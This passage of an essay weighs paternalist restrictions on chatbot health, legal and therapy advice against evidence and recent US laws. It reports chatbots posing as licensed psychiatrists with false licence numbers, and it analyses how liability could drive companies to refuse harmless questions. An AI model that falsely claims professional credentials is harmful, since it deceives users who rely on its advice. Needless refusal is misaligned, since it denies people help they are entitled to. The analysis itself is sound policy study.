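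Few customers of personal genomic tests changed their prescription medicines without advice. *Prescription medication changes following direct-to-consumer personal genomic testing*, by Carere, VanderWeele and colleagues, covers 961 participants in the PGen study. Of these, 5.6% changed a prescription medicine because of their results, and nine people did so without first consulting a health professional (summarised in Medical Xpress, 2016). Those nine are under 1% of all participants but about one in six of those who made a change.

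Other research is broadly consistent with this. *Internet-Based Direct-to-Consumer Genetic Testing*, a review of the early literature, found no confirmation of the feared psychological harm and no sign that customers lived more healthily, as had been hoped. Customers were worse than experts at interpreting results. *The Patient in Precision Medicine* describes a study in which lay people interpreted most reports correctly but made more mistakes than genetic counsellors and overestimated how useful the results were.

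The FDA later let much of the service return in stages. In 2015 it authorised a carrier test for Bloom syndrome, a rare inherited disorder, and in 2017 it authorised risk reports on ten conditions, including Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. In 2018 it added a report on three variants in the BRCA genes, which raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and then one on how genes affect a person's response to certain drugs. The company had to show that its tests were accurate and that lay people could understand the reports.

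This history partly supports both sides. Officials and doctors who expected widespread panic and reckless changes of dose were largely wrong about the customers researchers studied. But the order to stop selling pushed the company to produce evidence it had failed to provide for years, and customers then got a better-tested product.

### Where the comparison with chatbots fails

A company can test beforehand whether lay people understand a genetic report, because the report is a fixed text with a limited number of possible results, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time. The PGen researchers also tested whether customers understood correct reports, while the main worry about chatbots is that users won't notice incorrect answers. Someone could fully understand an incorrect answer about ibuprofen and still be misled by it.

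The prescription system also protected customers, since anyone who wanted a new drug because of a genetic report had to see a doctor first. Chatbot users can often bypass that system. The woman with the bad back, for example, can buy ibuprofen at a supermarket.

The two products may also affect people's confidence in opposite ways. PGen participants rated their own understanding of genetics before they got their results and again six months later (HuffPost, 2015). Their confidence fell, perhaps because the reports showed them how complicated the subject was. In the chatbot experiments, access to answers raised people's confidence, even on the film questions where the answers were nearly always wrong.

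One argument against restricting access is that people learn by using chatbots. They do learn some things, such as how to phrase a question and which details to include, but without feedback they don't learn how reliable a chatbot is. Learning is therefore a good reason to leave access open where mistakes do little harm and soon show up. For the argument to apply to drug doses, users would need some other source of feedback, such as practice questions with known answers.

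### A right to self-medicate

Jessica Flanigan takes the most radical position in this debate. She thinks adults should be able to buy prescription drugs without a prescription, which would make it very hard to justify hiding information about doses.

Flanigan's argument begins with two patients who have diabetes. Debbie's doctor recommends insulin, but she prefers to try diet and exercise. Danny's doctor recommends diet and exercise, but he would rather take insulin. Debbie may refuse treatment even if this endangers her health, because doctors must have a patient's informed consent. Danny can't get the treatment he wants because he needs a prescription. Flanigan argues that the reasons for respecting Debbie's choice apply equally to Danny's. In her view, respecting patients' decisions leads to better health overall, patients know best what is good for their lives as a whole, and people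 have authority over their own bodies.

One objection is that a right to refuse something doesn't normally include a right to obtain it. Injecting Debbie against her will would be assault, but refusing to sell Danny insulin would not. Flanigan acknowledges the difference but thinks informed consent protects more than freedom from assault. Doctors also may not lie to patients or withhold a diagnosis for the patients' own good, so informed consent must also protect people's authority to make medical decisions. Someone could accept this and still think authority over a decision doesn't include a right to every drug.

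Flanigan would keep some protections for patients. Regulators would test and certify drugs but couldn't forbid adults from using uncertified ones. Governments would still punish manufacturers for contaminated products, false claims and hidden risks, and pharmacists could keep dangerous drugs behind the counter to check that buyers were competent. The equivalent for chatbots would be public testing and certification, with adults free to use models that had failed.

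Critics doubt that this would protect people who don't know what they are doing. Craig Klugman argues, in a reply that Cato Unbound summarises, that patients lack the knowledge doctors and pharmacists spend years acquiring, and often have no time to gain it while ill.

Roberts (2020), in *How to Regulate the Right to Self-Medicate*, is sympathetic to Flanigan but finds a gap in her plan. In his version of Mill's bridge, an official website lists the bridge as unsafe, but the walker has never seen the site, so his choice isn't informed even though the information exists. Flanigan accepts that a bystander may stop the walker. Roberts also notes that, on her view, a manufacturer could avoid the duty to disclose risks by announcing that it was withholding some of them, because buyers would then know they were accepting unknown risks.

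The usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes informs users poorly, since it tells them there is a risk but not how large it is. Even Flanigan could therefore accept a soft paternalist's requirement that users pass a test of understanding before a chatbot states a dose.

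## How actual restrictions fare against the evidence

American lawmakers have so far preferred notices, lawsuits and bans to tests of whether users understand the risks. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Nationwide Wave Ahead* counts nearly 100 state measures and three federal proposals that lawmakers advanced in 2026. Some measures don't restrict an adult who already knows that a chatbot can be wrong, but others would deny the woman with the bad back most of what she wanted.

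### OpenAI's terms of use

OpenAI updated its usage policies on 29 October 2025, and people on LinkedIn soon claimed that ChatGPT could no longer give medical or legal advice. The Decoder reports that OpenAI denied this. Karan Singhal, who leads its health AI team, said the model's behaviour had not changed, and earlier versions of the policies had also mentioned advice that requires a licence.

OpenAI's policies forbid using its tools to provide "tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The law firm Baker Donelson reads this as an attempt to limit OpenAI's liability, and notes that users can still ask for legal, medical and financial advice. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* quotes a similar view, that the company is telling people "You use this at your own risk".

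OpenAI meanwhile took its products in the other direction, launching ChatGPT Health less than three months later, when medical disclaimers had almost vanished from chatbots' answers. The terms can inform only people who read them, and even warnings directly above a chat have had little consistent effect. The terms need no paternalist justification, because they protect the company and leave users free to ask what they like.

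### Disclosure duties

A disclosure duty requires a company to tell users that they are talking to a machine. New York's Senate Bill S7263 would have required this notice to be at least as large as the largest text on the website. A committee of the New York State Bar Association objected in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026) that a notice that large would often be impracticable.

A notice that a chatbot is an AI helps only people who think they are talking to a person or forget that they aren't. That may include some users of companion apps, but hardly anyone who opens ChatGPT. In Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues' experiment on quarrels, a plain AI label had no detectable effect. Users would learn more from published error rates.

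California has moved a little closer to this with a September 2026 law that requires developers to assess a model's risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Similar audits could test whether adult lay users notice a model's mistakes. Audits and notices don't need a paternalist justification, because neither withholds answers from users.

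### Posing as a licensed professional

In spring 2026, a Pennsylvania state investigator opened a free account on Character.AI, a website where users create chatbot characters for others to talk to. He searched for "psychiatry" and chose "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told the chatbot he felt sad, empty and tired all the time. It mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment.

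According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), when the investigator asked the chatbot whether it could assess him for medication, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have studied at Imperial College London and to hold a Pennsylvania licence, and gave a false licence number. By 17 April, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

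The state sued Character Technologies, the company behind the site, on 1 May for the unlawful practice of medicine. The state is seeking a preliminary injunction, and the court does not appear to have ruled yet. Dechert, a law firm, points out that a user created Emilie, so the court may have to decide how far the company is responsible for a character it didn't write.

Under Pennsylvania law, the state doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt, so the complaint doesn't establish how many people believed Emilie was a doctor. Many may have been playing along, and the investigator knew he was talking to a program. But it is reasonable to assume that a claimed licence makes some people trust advice more. A sceptical user could look up the licence number, though most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a source link.

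A ban on false credentials prevents deception, so it needs no paternalist justification. The rule could still allow harmless role-play by letting a chatbot play a doctor but requiring it to drop the role when someone sincerely asks about its licence, which Emilie failed to do.

### Liability for harmful advice

Liability lets a chatbot answer but makes the company pay if the answer does harm. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* covers a pastor's claim that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says he put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports that a Canadian mother is suing over her daughter's death. Character.AI and Google settled several cases over the suicides of minors in January 2026,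 according to StateScoop's *New York considers bill that would ban chatbots from giving legal, medical advice*.

Allegations and settlements don't establish how much harm chatbots cause. To decide the pastor's case, a court would have to consider what he would have done without ChatGPT, a comparison most experiments leave out.

Liability assumes that a company can prevent dangerous answers more easily than users can spot them. The evidence supports this for lay users, who rarely know which answers to doubt. However, a liable company pays for the errors its chatbot causes and earns almost nothing from those it prevents. Suppose that answering 1,000 questions prevents 16 errors and causes one, roughly the ratio calculated earlier from Shaw and Nave's Study 1. If each error costs someone $10,000, users as a group are $150,000 better off. But if the company earns five cents a question and has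 to pay for the one error, it loses $9,950 by answering, so it will refuse to answer such questions.

Liability based on fault would weaken this incentive to refuse. If a company owes damages only when it skipped a reasonable precaution, such as asking which other medicines someone takes, it can take the precaution and keep answering.

Making companies pay compensation isn't paternalistic. A law that stopped informed adults from waiving their right to sue in exchange for an answer would be harder to defend without appealing to paternalism, unless the company had left them no real choice.

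### Age limits on companion chatbots

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on chatbots and minors, S9051B, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that the law bans 12 categories of features for children, including pretending to be human, encouraging self-harm and holding lewd conversations. City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* (2026) also lists unsupervised therapy and simulated emotion that creates false companionship among the banned features.

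The law applies to nearly any AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", although its supporters talk mainly about companion apps. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) points out that this definition isn't limited to products sold as companions. The law also protects any user whose age the company hasn't checked, so an adult who declines the check will get the child's version. Companies must offer several ways to prove age, including one that doesn't require government identification. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

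The law is based on the assumption that children need more protection from chatbots than adults do. That is plausible, but the experiments on reliance mostly tested adults and university students, so they can't confirm it. The case for the law rests more on children's general vulnerability and on deaths such as the one in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Protecting children is the least controversial kind of paternalism, and the law limits the burden on adults by requiring companies to delete the age data afterwards.

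Some teenagers will get round the checks, perhaps by lying about their age on a less careful site or by downloading an open-weight model, which can run on their own computers without the safeguards of a commercial app. If many do, the law will have moved the most determined teenagers to products with no crisis messages.

### Supervised prescribing in Utah

In Utah's pilot with Doctronic, an AI renews prescriptions, which normally requires a licence. Doctors check every renewal at first, and the share they check then falls in stages to 5 to 10%. The pilot relies on doctors, rather than patients, to catch mistakes early on, and on the early results to predict later ones. Both are uncertain. If doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious mistake, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 1.2%. If the AI later makes ten serious mistakes in 10,000 renewals, a random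 5% sample has a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample has a 65% chance.

The doctors who review renewals may also start to approve whatever they see, as the pilots did when they trusted a false fire alert. The state could test this by slipping a few deliberately wrong renewals into their queue and counting how many they catch, as long as no patient receives the drugs.

The pilot loosens prescription rules that are partly paternalistic, so patients lose nothing they had before. It suits renewals particularly well because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the record shows what the patient takes. An open-ended conversation about a new symptom has neither advantage.

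### Bans on AI therapy

Since August 2025, Illinois has barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work but may not let it treat clients or make treatment decisions by itself. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The New York State Bar Association committee cites this law, along with others in Nevada and Utah, as evidence that states have often started with mental health when regulating AI. Utah's milder law allows mental-health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits what companies may do with users' data.

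The Illinois ban assumes that people can't judge whether an AI therapist is helping them. The study of Claude conversations by Sharma, McCain and colleagues provides some support for this, since users tended to approve of the riskier conversations. But someone who can't get an appointment may have no therapist to turn to instead, and the ban applies equally to a carefully tested product and a carelessly made one.

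The Illinois law may also protect the wrong people. It exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so a general-purpose chatbot can probably still discuss a user's depression. The lawsuits over suicides involve ChatGPT and Character.AI, neither of which is sold as therapy. Someone in Illinois who loses a therapy app may tell ChatGPT the same things instead.

For adults, the ban depends mostly on paternalism. Soft paternalism can justify it for people who think the software has a clinician's skill. If someone has tried both a clinician and a chatbot, knows the difference and prefers the chatbot, only hard paternalism could justify denying it to her for her own good.

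### New York's Senate Bill S7263

New York's S7263 originally went further than the Illinois ban because it covered many professions, including medicine, pharmacy, nursing, dentistry, psychology, social work, engineering, architecture and veterinary medicine. Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced it in April 2025. The original text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), would have forbidden anyone who runs a chatbot to let it provide "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a licensing crime, or the unlawful practice of law, if a person provided it.

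Gonzalez has consistently described the bill as a ban on impersonation. In City & State's *Don't let AI chatbots pretend to be doctors and lawyers* (2026), she argues that people who pretend to be doctors face criminal charges, so companies whose chatbots do the same should be liable. She accepts that many people consult chatbots because they can't get or afford a professional, and she promises that chatbots could still give advice, much as friends do.

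The lawyer Oliver Roberts replies in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) that the bill's original text didn't require a false claim of any kind. He was right. The bill relied on two crimes in New York's education law: using a professional title without a licence and practising without one. Someone can commit the second while admitting they have no licence.

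The number of answers this would have blocked is less clear. New York defines medicine broadly enough to include diagnosing or prescribing for any pain. Friends can discuss ibuprofen without breaking the law, as Gonzalez says, but a company that advises millions of strangers doesn't look much like a friend. A cautious company would probably have refused to answer the woman's question rather than let a court decide whether the answer counted as prescribing.

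The bill's supporters also wanted to do more than prevent impersonation. Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, quotes a description of the bill as one that "ensures professional advice is provided only by human professionals". This description fits the bill's original text better than the promise that chatbots could keep advising people.

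Under the bill's original text, a company could not escape liability merely by telling users that they were talking to a machine, because the bill prohibited giving the advice at all. The Business Council of New York State's *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026) calls this strict liability for honest conduct.

Gonzalez defends the rule by citing a test by the television station NBC4, in which a Character.AI chatbot claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a real California doctor's licence number, even though the site displayed a disclaimer. The test is a good reason not to let a disclaimer excuse a lie, but it doesn't show that a company should be liable when its chatbot hasn't lied. The evidence that disclaimers do little to change what users believe would be a better argument for that liability, but the bill's supporters would also have to show that the advice does more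 harm than good.

Roberts also objects that the bill left "substantive" and "permit" undefined, and that companies would withdraw features that people without lawyers need. He criticises the bill's exemption for developers who license their technology to others and gives ChatGPT as an example, but OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself and would still have been liable for it. If a small charity had built a chatbot for tenants on OpenAI's model, though, the charity, not OpenAI, would have been liable.

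Both critics have a stake in the bill, since Roberts runs an AI company and the Business Council represents employers. The bar association's committee, whose members might gain from less competition, supported it. But even the committee wanted the bill to proceed one profession at a time, starting where the public's health, safety or constitutional rights were most at risk.

In May 2026, the New York State Senate amended the bill along the lines critics had asked for, as the new text shows.

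| | Original text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Letting a chatbot give advice that would be unlicensed practice by a person | Knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional |
| Who can sue | Anyone harmed, for actual damages | The attorney general |
| Money at stake | Actual damages, plus legal fees if the violation was wilful | Penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
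| Does a notice that it is AI prevent liability? | No | No |
| User deliberately gets round the safeguards | No exemption | Company not liable |

The amendment turned one of the most intrusive measures into one of the least intrusive. The original bill would have needed a paternalist justification because it kept honest advice from adults who wanted it, but the amended bill needs no such justification. Disregarding disclaimers also makes more sense now that the offence is making a false claim. The bill's title still refers to liability for damages, although the text no longer gives injured users a right to claim them.

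Neither version has become law. The Senate put the bill on its floor calendar on 4 March 2026, amended it on 26 May and returned it to the Rules Committee on 5 June, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025), which lists no floor vote. The legislature adjourned on 5 June. The *2026 Health/Mental Hygiene End of Session Bill Summary* (2026) from NYSAFP, the state's family doctors' group, explains that bills that had not passed both houses will die and need new numbers next session. Gonzalez would have to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

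### Three cases

The five premises of the argument for restriction hold up differently for different users. The table applies them to an adult with a sudden severe headache, a tenant facing eviction without a lawyer, and a person in a mental-health crisis.

| Premise | Headache | Eviction | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance is not fully voluntary | Often, since the user can't know that small changes in wording alter the advice | Often, since the tenant may think the chatbot knows local law | Often, because of the person's state of mind |
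| Many users are in this position | Probably | Probably | A small share, but many people |
| Access does more harm than good in an identifiable area | Not shown | Doubtful for most questions | Likely for a few kinds of response |
| Nothing less intrusive would be enough | No | No | Sometimes |
| The company or government can identify the area better than users | Yes, if a company has tested with lay users | Doubtful | Yes, for obvious dangers |

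The case for restricting chatbot advice about a headache is weaker than it first looks. Users can't guard against advice that changes with small differences in wording, but chatbot users in the trial by Bean and colleagues chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, and newer models have done well on textbook emergencies. If a chatbot refused to answer at midnight, many people would go back to a search engine or go to bed.

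A company can also reduce the danger without making its chatbot refuse to answer. The chatbot could ask how suddenly the pain began and whether the person has a stiff neck or confusion, and put the advice to call an ambulance at the top of its answer. The original S7263 might have discouraged this, because telling someone that a headache could be a brain bleed comes close to a diagnosis. A cautious company might have had the chatbot say only "see a doctor," without the reason to hurry.

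This case therefore supports testing chatbots with lay users and holding companies liable when they are at fault. A company should pay for the harm if its own tests showed that small changes in wording produced dangerous advice and it did nothing.

For a tenant facing eviction, the main danger may be doing nothing. In many American courts, tenants who don't respond or appear can lose automatically, and most low-income people get little or no legal help. Suppose 100 tenants have no lawyer, and 50 of them would miss the deadline to respond. With a chatbot's help, 30 of those 50 respond in time, but five tenants who would have met the deadline miss it because the chatbot gives them the wrong date. In this example, a ban would prevent five missed deadlines but cause 30.

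Those numbers are invented, and the result could reverse if the chatbot often got deadlines wrong. A chatbot could avoid many errors by asking where the tenant lives and when the papers arrived, but Escher and colleagues found that chatbots neglected this sort of follow-up question. A state government probably won't know in advance which local rules each model gets wrong. If it bans the advice anyway, tenants may turn to online forums or to unlicensed people who charge for filling in forms.

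The ban on impersonation fits this case well. A tenant who thinks she has found a lawyer may stop looking for one, and may type admissions that she wrongly believes are confidential. Liability would be of limited help to her, because if she can't find a lawyer to save her home, she will also struggle to find one to sue a technology company. The original S7263 offered legal fees only for wilful violations, so few lawyers would have had a reason to take a small claim. Enforcement by the attorney general would at least not require her to find a lawyer.

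A person in crisis may know that chatbots make mistakes. Distress or delusion, which Mill's exceptions already cover, weakens their choice, so correcting their beliefs about accuracy won't be enough. Some responses, such as instructions for suicide or agreement that the neighbours are plotting, can also do great harm and have little value to that person. Soft paternalism justifies blocking such responses even if the person objects.

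This doesn't justify ending the conversation. Yolin notes that New York has required companion chatbots since November 2025 to make reasonable efforts to detect and address signs of suicidal thinking. Such detection will produce many false alarms. Suppose 150 of 100,000 users are in crisis, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 135 people in crisis and about 1,000 who are not, so about one flagged user in eight is in crisis. The chatbot's response has to be acceptable to the other seven too, so it can offer to call a helpline or draft a message to a friend, but it shouldn't lock the account.

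Some people will look for the blocked instructions in an open-weight model. This objection to restriction is weaker here than in the tenant's case because suicidal crises are often short, so a delay can save someone's life even if the information is available elsewhere. For the tenant, each day spent looking for another source brings the deadline closer.
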